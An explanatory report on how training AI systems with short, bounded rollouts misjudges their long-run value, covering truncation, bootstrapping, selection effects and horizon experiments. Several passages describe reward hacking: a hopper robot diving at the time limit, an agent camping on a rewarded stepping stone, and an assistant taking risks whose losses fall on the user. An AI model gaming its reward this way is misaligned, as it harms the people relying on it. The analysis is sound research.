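# How training on short, bounded rollouts misestimates long-run value in deployment

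## What a bounded rollout measures and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train robots, game-playing systems and, increasingly, language models that write code or deal with customers. Each attempt has to end, but its consequences may continue. For example, an assistant can write code in ten minutes that passes every test, and a programmer can then spend months working around it. The score can overstate or understate what the system is worth to that programmer.

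### Policies, rollouts and horizons

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it can observe. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The environment is whatever the policy acts on, such as a simulated robot or a computer terminal, and a reward is a number assigned to what happens there. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, defines the agent's goal as maximising cumulative reward and treats "trajectory", "episode" and "rollout" as synonyms. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, a glossary for people who train language models, uses "rollout" for both the act of running a policy and the ordered record it produces.

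In this report, a rollout is one recorded run from a start to a stop, and an episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward before the environment resets. The two usually coincide, but *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trains an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, carries some unfinished runs over into the next round of training. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps, turns or days after which a rollout or its scoring stops.

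In practice, a horizon often combines several limits, and the run ends when it reaches any one of them. The search agent in *VSearcher* (2026) is limited to 30 tool calls, 28,000 new tokens and two and a half hours. The command-line agents trained in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) are limited to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens of context.

A run can end because the task is over or because time ran out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for reinforcement learning, calls the first termination and the second truncation. In the paper's example of a race, a car loses nothing by crashing just past the finish line if the race really ends after a set number of laps. But if the line only marks where time ran out, the policy should drive more slowly and safely, as though the race continues.

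Learning algorithms handle the difference between termination and truncation through a value function, which is the total reward a policy can expect from a given state onwards. After a termination that value is zero. After a truncation it is unknown, so algorithms usually bootstrap, adding a learned estimate of the last state's value in place of the missing rewards. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) call it a common mistake to treat a time limit as a real ending when the task itself has none. Their smallest example is a task that does end at its time limit. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. If the agent knows the limit, its best plan is to wait and jump at the last step. This plan gets the maximum score within the limit, but if the task continued,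 the agent would lose 1 at every further step.

Language-model training often applies a rule to runs that hit a limit, without estimating what would have come next. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a response that hits the length limit typically scores 0, even if it would have been correct when complete. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, first penalizes such responses, then reports that training is much more stable when they are left out of the update. In *FrogNano* (2026), a coding agent that solves its task but hits a limit earns 0.5, while a completed solution can earn 1. Wei and colleagues report that developers of open-source language models have also largely dropped the critic, the separate network that learns the value function. When Wei and colleagues use a critic in their own experiments, it predicts reward inside the run, and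 they set the value after the final step to zero.

A run that terminates properly is a more difficult case. When an agent hands in its code, the run is over, so the algorithm assigns zero value to everything afterwards, even though that is when the user starts using the code. Bootstrapping cannot fix this by itself, because the algorithm receives no reward after the hand-in from which it could learn an estimate.

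### Why developers keep rollouts short

Rollouts are bounded mostly because generating them takes so much time and compute. In each training step, the current policy generates a batch of rollouts, a checker scores them, and the scores update the policy, which must then generate fresh ones. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collect earlier measurements in which generating rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% or over 90% of a training step's time. They measured 49% themselves, and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. In all these cases, the update waited for every rollout in the batch, so a few very long ones delayed it and left the other machines idle.

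Longer runs also make training updates noisier. Each update needs an estimate of the direction in which to change the policy, and under outcome scoring that estimate spreads one final reward over every action in the run, so more actions add more chance variation. Wei and colleagues prove that, for a final reward between 0 and 1 and under some regularity conditions, the variance of the estimate grows at most in proportion to the horizon, whereas the standard bounds for rewards that accumulate step by step grow with its cube. They also measured the noise relative to the signal in two simulated control tasks. As the horizon grew by a factor of 40, from 5 to 200 actions, this relative noise rose from 13 to 533 in the simpler task and from 144 to 4,032 in the harder one. A developer who lengthens the run must therefore also use a larger batch or accept worse updates. *Double Horizon Model-Based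 Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same trade-off for rollouts inside a learned model of the environment, where a longer run reduces bias but can raise variance.

Waiting for long-run outcomes also slows training. A full attempt at one of the tasks in *KLong* can take more than 12 hours, which Liu and colleagues consider infeasible for end-to-end training. They stop the runs at a timeout, two hours for example, and lengthen it in stages. A training loop that waited for each 12-hour attempt could update the policy twice a day at best. One that waited a month for user outcomes would make twelve updates a year, each based on a policy that the developers had long since replaced.

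The last reason to use bounded rollouts is that they help a policy learn, apart from any money they save. Short episodes with frequent resets show the policy many different starting situations, which is why Pardo and colleagues recommend time limits even for tasks that have no natural end. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) removed the resets from five simulated robot tasks and compared the results with versions that reset at random, on average no more than once every hundred steps. Overall, the policies trained with resets were significantly better. Without resets, one robot that was supposed to stand up got stuck in a poor position and did not explore enough to leave it, whereas a reset would have moved it to a new one. A swimming robot drifted into joint angles further and further from any it had encountered before.

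### Rollout score and tail value

The rollout score is the total reward that a policy earns before the horizon. The tail value is the good or harm it causes after the horizon. Deployment value is what the system is worth to those who use it, over the whole time its effects last, so that

deployment value = rollout score + tail value.

The score, the tail and the system's worth are all averages over many runs. The score overstates the system's worth when the tail is negative and understates it when the tail is positive, in each case by the size of the tail. Pardo and colleagues split the value function the same way, into the reward up to the time limit plus the discounted value of the state the agent is in at that limit.

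Their version makes two assumptions that deployment often breaks. The first is that the same policy acts before and after the limit. Once a coding agent has handed in its work, the people who maintain the code do most of the acting, so the harm a bad patch does depends on them too. The second is the discount, a factor γ slightly below 1 that shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to bound how much reward a cut-off can leave out. If no single reward exceeds r and the run continues for k steps past its nominal end, the discounted reward still left out is at most r·γ^k/(1−γ). With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 at the nominal end and falls to 1 after about 460 more steps. The bound is useful for a simulated robot, but much less so for a company whose database fails a month after the agent touched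 it, because the company does not discount the failure by the number of tokens in between.

### Gaps that a longer run need not close

The sum above also depends on two unsafe assumptions, that the reward counts everything that matters before the horizon and that training resembles use. What follows is mainly about the cut-off in time, but three other causes can produce a gap that looks much the same.

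Some qualities never enter the score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, which tests an agent on airline and retail requests and passes or fails it according to the final state of a database. Afterwards the participants rated qualities such as efficiency, the flow of the conversation and whether they would use the agent again. The pass-or-fail reward was largely unrelated to the quality they perceived. Everything the participants rated had already happened when the conversation ended, so a longer horizon with the same reward would have missed it too.

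Resets help with learning, but they also erase whatever a run leaves behind. An agent that forgets to delete one temporary file per task does no visible harm in a fresh copy of the system, however long anyone watches that copy. After thousands of tasks on one machine, though, the files fill the disk. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), on agents that operate phones, reports that a complete phone reset takes several minutes. Its training system therefore only returns to the home screen after each episode, so changes to files or the clipboard can persist into the next task. No local reset can undo a social media post, because the post exists outside the phone.

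Users and environments in deployment may also differ from those in training. Developers often have a language model play the user, and Zhou and colleagues found that such simulated users are too cooperative. They state everything at the start and seldom push back when the agent errs, so agents succeed more often than they do with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from four countries, found that testing with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Both studies are about evaluation, but a policy trained with the same simulated users would learn to satisfy them.

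Real cases tend to mix these causes. Suppose a team regrets adopting a coding agent. Its patches were hard to read, which a reviewer could have scored on the day, but the resulting problems appeared over the following months. They compounded because each patch built on the last, whereas every training task had started from a clean copy of the code. The team's code was also larger and older than anything in the training set. One can ask whether scoring later, scoring more qualities of the patches, carrying the codebase over between tasks, or training on different code would have exposed the problem on its own, though often more than one of these changes would have.

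### Three policies

This example uses invented numbers to compare three policies for fixing software faults. The quick policy patches the symptom, the thorough policy finds the cause, and the investing policy spends part of its time on tests and on tidying the surrounding code. The investing policy therefore completes less of the requested work before the horizon, but it makes later changes easier.

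| Policy | Rollout score | Tail value | Deployment value | Score minus deployment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Thorough | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Investing | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Training on the rollout score selects the quick policy, which is the worst of the three. The score overstates the worth of the quick and thorough policies, understates that of the investing one, and ranks the three in reverse order of worth.

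The rollout scores in the table can lead to two kinds of mistake. The first is about how much a system is worth, which matters to someone deciding whether to use it. If the quick policy costs 0.5 to run, it looks worth using by its score but not by its deployment value. The second is about which system is better, and training depends mostly on this comparison. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for language models, the algorithm runs the same task several times and, in its simplest form, credits each run with its reward minus the group's average. Suppose one model sometimes works in each of the three styles, and a group contains one run of each. By rollout score, the average is 0.73 and the credits are +0.17 for quick, +0.07 for thorough and −0.23 for investing. By deployment value, the average is 0.63 and the credits are −0.33, +0.07 and +0.27. Training on rollout scores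 therefore gives the quick and investing runs credit with the wrong sign. The thorough run gets the same credit both times because its score is too high by 0.1, which is also the group's average error.

A large error can therefore leave the choice between policies unaffected. If all three had a tail of −0.3, every score would be too high by 0.3 and training would still favor the best policy. When scores are close, even a small error can lead to the wrong choice. If two policies score 0.80 and 0.79 and have tails of −0.02 and zero, their total values are 0.78 and 0.79, so the lower-scoring policy is better, though picking the other loses only 0.01 in value.

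## When a short-rollout score ranks policies wrongly

Choosing policies by their short-rollout scores loses long-run value only when the policies differ in how much value they produce after the rollout ends. The loss depends on how large those differences are and on whether high-scoring policies tend to do badly afterward.

### How much value can lie beyond the horizon

The earlier bound on discounted rewards also limits the size of a tail. If every reward lies between 0 and R_max and discounting begins at the first step, the tail after step H is at most

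γ^H × R_max / (1 − γ),

which is a share γ^H of the most that any policy can earn in total. For H = 100, this share is 37% when γ is 0.99 and 90% when γ is 0.999. Bringing it down to 1% takes ten times as many steps with the higher discount factor, about 4,600 instead of 460.

*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) uses the bound to replace an endless task with a finite one inside a proof. It cuts the task off after ln(4V_max/ε)/(1−γ) steps, where V_max is the largest possible discounted total and ε is the accepted error. The omitted steps then contribute at most ε/4 to the discounted total. Making ε ten times smaller adds only about 230 steps at γ = 0.99. Moving γ closer to 1 lengthens the horizon much faster, in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

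If rewards can fall as low as −R_max, a tail can be as far below zero as above it, so two tails can differ by up to twice the bound. Without discounting, as in the earlier case of the failing database, the tail has no bound.

### Why equal tails leave the choice intact

Let S be a policy's rollout score and T its tail value, and suppose that the tails of any two candidate policies differ by at most d. Let a be the policy with the highest score and b the policy with the highest deployment value. Then:

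1. The loss from choosing a is [S(b) + T(b)] − [S(a) + T(a)] = [S(b) − S(a)] + [T(b) − T(a)].
2. The first bracket is at most 0, because a has the highest score.
3. The second bracket is at most d, so the loss is at most d.

When the tails are equal, d is 0 and the score selects the best policy. By the same reasoning, two policies are ranked correctly whenever their scores differ by more than d. In the earlier example of the quick, thorough and investing policies, d was 1.0 and the actual loss was 0.6.

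Developers have only estimates of the scores. If each estimate is within e of the true average, the loss is at most d + 2e. Running more rollouts shrinks e but does not change d. A wider search for policies may raise d, because it adds candidates that behave less alike after the cut-off.

### What harder selection does

The bound d describes the worst case. The usual case depends on how scores and tails vary together. Suppose that across the candidate policies they are jointly normal with correlation r, and write sd for the standard deviation across policies. A policy that scores one point higher then has a tail that is higher on average by r × sd(tail)/sd(score). Adding the point of score itself, each extra point changes expected deployment value by

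1 + r × sd(tail) / sd(score).

The table below uses invented numbers. Scores average 0.5 across policies, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and tails average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A developer compares some number of policies and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Policies compared | Average score of the winner | Its average worth if r = −0.6 | If r = −0.2 | If r = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
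| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.02 |

With r = −0.6, each extra point of score lowers expected worth by 0.8. The best-scoring policy out of 1,000 is worth less than half as much as one picked at random, even though its score is higher than any previous winner's. With r = −0.2, harder selection still helps, because each extra point of score adds 0.4 to expected worth, but the score increasingly overstates the winner's worth. With r = +0.2, the score understates the winner's worth. Coding agents could fit this last case if clear code made it easier both to pass today's tests and for someone else to change the program next year.

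Selection does harm only when r is below −sd(score)/sd(tail). Since a correlation cannot be lower than −1, the tails must vary more than the scores. This can happen even if the tails don't change, because scores bunch together once most candidates pass nearly every test. A weaker negative correlation is then enough to make selection harmful. If sd(score) in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.05 and nothing else changed, the gain of 0.4 per point at r = −0.2 would become a loss of 0.2.

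The formula describes a choice among existing policies, but training can produce policies unlike any of them. For these new policies, the relation between score and tail may be much steeper or may reverse. A mild correlation among existing policies is therefore weak evidence about the policies a long training run will produce.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe a related effect in business decisions. Someone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that erred upwards. For example, if three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulation results in *Correction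 to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), but the disappointment was still smaller when the true values were further apart.

Independent normal errors of equal size have a milder effect than the one in the r = −0.6 column. Each extra point of estimated value still raises expected true value by between 0 and 1 point, so harder selection still helps on average, even though the chosen policies tend to fall short of their estimates. More measurement also removes this shortfall. But when the estimate ignores value that arrives after the rollout ends, an extra point of estimated value can lower expected true value, and more rollouts of the same length will not reveal the problem.

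### Greedy and patient actions

In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) construct small environments in which a short horizon leads to losses of any size. They study offline learning, where a policy learns from a fixed log of past runs and cannot try anything new.

In one environment, the agent chooses between a greedy action, which earns 1, and a patient action, which earns 0, at each of H + 1 steps. If it has chosen the greedy action even once, it falls into a trap with a reward of −M when the run ends. With H = 9 and M = 100, always choosing the greedy action scores 10 before the cut-off but has a true return of −90. Always choosing the patient action scores 0 and has a true return of 0. Increasing M makes the loss arbitrarily large without changing either policy's score before the cut-off.

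A longer horizon would rank these two policies correctly, but it would not make the better one easy to find. An agent that replaces one of its ten greedy actions with a patient one drops from −90 to −91, because it still falls into the trap and earns one point less. Each further replacement loses another point, down to −99, until replacing the last greedy action raises the return to 0. A method that improves a policy by small changes could therefore stay at −90 even when the horizon is long enough to include the trap.

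Nidadala and Guthi's other two environments remove the information a learner would need. In both, the first action decides whether the run ends with a reward of 1 or 0, but the log contains only H-step windows that begin after that action. In one environment, the steps between the first action and the reward look the same whichever action the agent took. In the other, the steps differ, but the encoder gives both branches the same features, and every window stops before the states that would distinguish them. The two actions therefore leave identical records, and no amount of this data can show which was better. Excerpts from the middle of software projects could have the same defect if the projects' success depended on an early choice of database that the excerpts never show.

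Nidadala and Guthi define H-sufficiency to describe when short segments are enough. A problem and its log are H-sufficient if every policy that produces the same H-step segments as the best policy also has the same full return. They present this as a condition for using short segments safely, but it cannot guarantee a good choice by itself. In the greedy and patient environment, the segments distinguish the two policies because only one earns rewards in them, but a learner that maximises the truncated return still picks the wrong one. The learner also needs what Nidadala and Guthi call objective consistency, which means that the truncated return ranks policies in the same order as the full return.

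### How far bootstrapping escapes the problem

Nidadala and Guthi criticise short-horizon value targets, among other methods, and these targets usually involve bootstrapping. But their proofs cover only learners whose data omits the decisive part of a run, or that compare policies by truncated returns alone. Bootstrapping can do better when the log includes the end of the run.

In the greedy and patient environment, a learner can come to choose patience by looking at only one step at a time, if the log contains examples of every step, including the last one into the trap, and records the flag as part of the state. The learner first computes that being just before the trap with the flag set is worth −100. One step back, a first greedy action is worth 1 − 100 = −99, while staying patient is worth 0. Repeating this back to the start gives −90 for a greedy first action and 0 for a patient one,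 so the learner chooses patience.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner has enough one-step samples of every action in every state, it can estimate a model of the environment and compute the best policy for that model, which with high probability gets close to the best long-run return. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/(1−γ)³, so moving from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 takes about a thousand times as many. The state must also contain everything that affects later rewards, and the samples must cover the steps where those rewards arrive. Developers often lack both for the period after an agent hands in its work.

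Until the learner has seen those steps, it has to assume a value at the cut-off, which may be wrong. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) proves that, for planning with a known model, when the effects of a decision fade with time, the resulting error shrinks by at least a constant factor for every fixed number of steps between the decision and the cut-off. The flag in Nidadala and Guthi's example never fades, so if a learner stopped before the trap and assumed a value of zero there, its estimate for the first action would be off by the full 100.

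A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can still take account of distant events if it has a good estimate of the rewards that follow. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a learned estimate of those later rewards to the total over its first few steps. In one simulated control task, agents with planning horizons of 5 and 9 steps eventually reached the same performance, though the 9-step agent got there sooner.

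### An agent with little left to lose

A short horizon can also make an agent take more risk than the person who relies on it would want. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent whose rewards add to or reduce a budget. If the budget reaches zero, the run ends, so the agent earns nothing more but cannot lose more than it had, just as the owner of a limited company can lose only what they invested.

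One of their examples is an assistant talking to a person with limited patience. Asking for more detail always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 90% of the time and otherwise loses 20, which averages 7. An extremely detailed answer earns 10 95% of the time and otherwise loses 100, which averages 4.5. If the patience budget is 10 and only one round remains, the assistant can lose at most 10. Its three options then average 1, 8 and 9, so it gives the extremely detailed answer. The moderate answer is better for the person, who bears the whole loss.

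Ending the run early loses more reward when more rounds remain. At about 7 per round, a 5% risk of ending the conversation reduces the agent's expected reward by roughly 35 when 100 rounds remain and 70 when 200 do. Playing safe means getting 1 instead of 7 for some rounds while the budget recovers, and this loss does not keep growing with the horizon. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare optimal policies at different horizons, the agent takes the risky action at a horizon of 100 but not at 200. A person who needs the agent for 200 rounds but has it plan for 100 can therefore get the risky policy, even though the person and the agent value each outcome the same way.

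They also estimate that the extra horizon needed before the agent switches to the safe action is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the difference in survival probability between the safe and risky actions. If the risky action is only slightly more likely to end the run, the required extension is long. A modest increase in horizon is therefore least likely to deter the agent when the disaster it risks is rare.

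A larger penalty does not help either, because an agent with a budget of 10 treats a loss of 1,000 the same as a loss of 100. The designer can instead raise the reward for a safe alternative, as long as that alternative cannot lead to the outcome the designer wants to prevent. A long horizon causes a different distortion. An agent with a low budget may then put survival ahead of expected reward and keep asking for more detail when the person would prefer an answer. The model assumes a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent, so the figures of 100 and 200 should not guide the choice of horizon for a real assistant.

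### Paying for progress as if it were the goal

If the good outcome lies beyond the rollout's horizon, a designer might reward states that usually lead to it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that this can go badly wrong. They distinguish a state's reward, which the agent earns by being there, from its value, which also includes everything the agent can expect to earn afterwards. A state that usually leads to a good outcome has high value, but it may have no reward of its own.

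The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, where it earns 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes it to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can go on to the goal, earn a large reward M and return to the common state, or stay on the stepping stone and receive −1 at every step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that keeps going to the goal earns 0.97 per step on average.

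Suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward. By this measure, going to the goal yields 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone yields 5. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into reward has this result if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They attribute this sensitivity to an environment where the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can occupy the stepping stone, which is valuable though unrewarding, as often as it chooses.

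People who rate short clips of behaviour can introduce this error, as can designers who specify the reward by hand. A rater who compares two clips naturally considers what each is likely to lead to, but a common method for learning a reward from such choices assumes that the rater considers only what the agent earned within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for comparisons of single steps, this mismatch makes the learned reward equal the value function plus a constant. They connect this result to an earlier experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key. When trained on a reward learned from people, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that receives reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. The therapist could keep collecting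 reward by repeating that exercise indefinitely, but would stop receiving it if the patient were cured.

Bootstrapping uses the same knowledge about the future, but adds it only once, where the run stops. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a similar model of rating, in which the rater's choice depends on the rewards within each clip plus the value of its last state. The learner estimates reward and value separately. Marklund and colleagues also cite a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell that rewards progress without changing which policy is best. The extra reward depends on the change in the estimated value of the agent's state, so in this example standing still on the stepping stone would earn nothing extra.

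The number of times an agent can collect a reward therefore matters. A single reward for readable code at the end of a task is hard to exploit by repeating actions, but an agent rewarded for each test it writes can keep writing tests indefinitely. The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar behaviour in more complex environments, though they doubt that real learned rewards will fit their exact definition.

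### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

Looking further ahead can also make a policy worse if the agent's predictions are inaccurate. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that estimates a model of its environment from data and then computes the best plan in that model. The task fixes one discount factor, γ_eval, which is used to evaluate the plan in the real environment. The agent plans with a separate discount factor, γ, which may be lower.

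They prove an upper limit on the plan's loss that is the sum of two terms. The first, (γ_eval − γ) × R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)), bounds the loss from looking less far ahead and is zero when γ equals γ_eval. The second bounds the loss from errors in the model. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, but it also contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by at least 100. With little data, the sum can be lowest at an intermediate γ.

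A longer planning horizon also increases the number of policies that could be optimal. At γ = 0 and without ties, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal, whatever future the model predicts. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy can be optimal under some model. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be. With so many candidates, a planner can pick one that looks good only because of chance patterns in the data. This is the optimizer's curse again, with an erroneous model producing the estimates.

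The proven limit is too loose to use for setting a horizon. For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first part alone comes to 90 out of a possible 100. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short recorded runs. Although γ_eval was 0.99, the best γ for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. If 1/(1−γ) is read as the number of steps the planner looks ahead, it did best looking two or three steps ahead, while γ_eval corresponds to 100.

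A second experiment used an accurate simulator but limited how many possible futures the agent could sample while planning in a large puzzle. An intermediate search depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Later work supports the pattern. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) finds that heavier discounting, more random exploration and simpler policies all help up to a point and then hurt. In *POMRL* (2022), the best planning horizon lengthens when the learner has more samples or better prior knowledge of the environment. *HaM-World* (2026) tests a neural-network model on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard 6 steps, and planning took more than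 three times as long.

These findings fit with the earlier counterexamples because ignoring the tail is sensible only when the tails differ little compared with the error in estimating them. In a small example, policy A scores 0.1 more than policy B, and a developer estimates the difference between their tails with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. If B's tail is better by 0.3, B is the better policy. A developer who uses only the score never selects B, while one who adds the tail estimate selects it 66% of the time. If the tails are equal, A is better, and adding the estimate reduces the chance of selecting it from 100% to 58%.

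*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies properties of the rewards and state transitions that limit how much a short plan can lose when the model is accurate. When the model is learned from data, the developer has to find a suitable horizon by testing. Jiang and colleagues repeatedly built one model from part of the data and judged its plans in a model built from the rest, which came close to the best fixed γ at each sample size. They warn that a small test set can make short-sighted policies look better than they are. The test also judged every plan by its long-run return, using γ_eval, so a developer who has recorded nothing after the horizon cannot run it and cannot tell whether a short horizon is filtering out noise or hiding a later loss.

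## Experiments that vary the length of training rollouts

A developer can test whether short rollouts hide a long-run loss by training the same system at several rollout lengths and evaluating every version over the same long run. Researchers have done this with simulated robots, neural network training and, more recently, language-model agents. The results depend on both the length of the rollout and how the training algorithm handles its end.

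### A robot that dives for the line

In the jump-or-stay task, Pardo and colleagues' smallest example, the best plan within the time limit is to jump at the last step. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left cannot learn this plan, because the last step looks the same as every other. Pardo and colleagues therefore added the remaining time to the agent's observations. Across 19 simulated control tasks, this significantly improved performance and stability. On some tasks, agents without the remaining time did as well at first but then stopped improving. As they got better, more of their runs lasted until the time limit, so they received different returns from states that looked alike.

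The clock also let agents exploit the time limit. In one task, a one-legged robot earns reward for hopping forward. With episodes of 300 steps, the agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining a little extra distance. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. The dive raises the rollout score but has a large negative tail, because a robot that has fallen earns nothing more.

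Pardo and colleagues then kept the episodes short but had the algorithm bootstrap from the estimated value of the last state when time ran out. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping. A robot in mid-dive when the episode ends now gets a low estimate because it is about to fall, while one in mid-hop gets a high estimate. They trained agents on 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. Agents trained with this method did significantly better than standard ones at both hopping and two-legged walking.

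They also report that a hopper robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps kept going for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The 200-step figure appears only in their introduction, and the experiment they describe in detail used 300. In either case, each training episode lasted no more than about two seconds.

A small grid world shows how much depends on the treatment of the ending. One corner is worth 50 and the opposite corner 20, each move costs 1, and every episode lasts at most three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on such episodes:

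- The standard agent treats the time limit as a real ending and has no clock. It always heads for the nearest goal, even when it cannot get there in time.
- The agent with a clock heads for the nearest goal if it has time and otherwise stays where it is, which is the best policy for a three-step task.
- The agent with bootstrapping always heads for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy if the task has no limit.

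Episodes started from random squares, so the third agent could combine values learned near the goal with values learned further away. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and recommend random starting states when short episodes would otherwise leave parts of the environment unexplored. Predictions for the hopper are reliable because each hop resembles the last, so its training data already contains what usually follows a cut-off.

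### Learning rates tuned over too few steps

Wu, Ren and colleagues studied a different kind of rollout, a stretch of neural-network training, in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018). The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. A developer can tune it automatically by training for a short stretch, measuring the loss (the network's error) and adjusting the rate to reduce it. Tuning may repeat this stretch thousands of times, so the stretch has to be much shorter than a full training run. Wu and colleagues found that even with stretches of 100 steps, this method chose learning rates too small by multiple orders of magnitude.

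They explain the error with a simple model, the noisy quadratic. The loss is shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. At each step, the algorithm is given the correct curvature but a randomly displaced minimum, which represents the noise from training on small batches of data. With a high learning rate, the weights bounce in the steep directions while moving steadily along the shallow ones. Lowering the rate reduces the bouncing at once, so the loss drops, but progress along the shallow directions almost stops.

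The following example uses invented numbers. The steep direction has a curvature of 1 and noise with a variance of 1, and the shallow direction has a curvature of 0.01 and no noise. Training at a learning rate of 0.5 has left the weights bouncing around the minimum in the steep direction and 10 units from it in the shallow one. The loss starts 0.67 above its lowest possible value.

| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 300 steps |
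|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 throughout | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 0.5, then 0.05 for the last 50 steps | 0.62 | 0.05 |

A tuner with a ten-step horizon selects a rate of 0.05, which leaves twice the loss after 300 steps. The best of the three schedules keeps the rate high for most of the run and lowers it only near the end.

Adding a short period of low-rate training to the test can reveal the hidden progress much sooner. If both runs continue from step 10 for 50 steps at a rate of 0.05, the run that began at 0.5 reaches 0.44 and the other reaches 0.48, so their order reverses. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a problem with 1,000 directions. When they followed each trial with 50 steps at a decaying learning rate, the initial rates that performed best were much higher than those that performed best by the loss at the original cut-off.

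In a 250-step run on that problem, a schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead finished with a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached with the best fixed learning rate and momentum. A schedule tuned for the loss at step 250 finished at 4.25.

The greedy choice is optimal in two special cases. The first is a problem without noise. There is then no bouncing to reduce, and choosing the learning rate and momentum one step at a time gives the lowest loss that any gradient-based method can reach at each step. The second is a spherical problem, where every direction has the same curvature and noise, trained without momentum. The expected squared distance from the minimum then fully describes the state of training. A smaller distance now allows a smaller distance at every later step, so the schedule with the lowest loss at the cut-off also leaves training in the best position to continue.

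Training a real network involves noise and directions of very different curvature. Wu and colleagues tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned over 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned over the full run. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but even the 1,000-step schedule led to noticeably more errors on test data. When they removed the noise by using the same batch for every step of a five-step lookahead, tuning produced learning rates so high that training became unstable.

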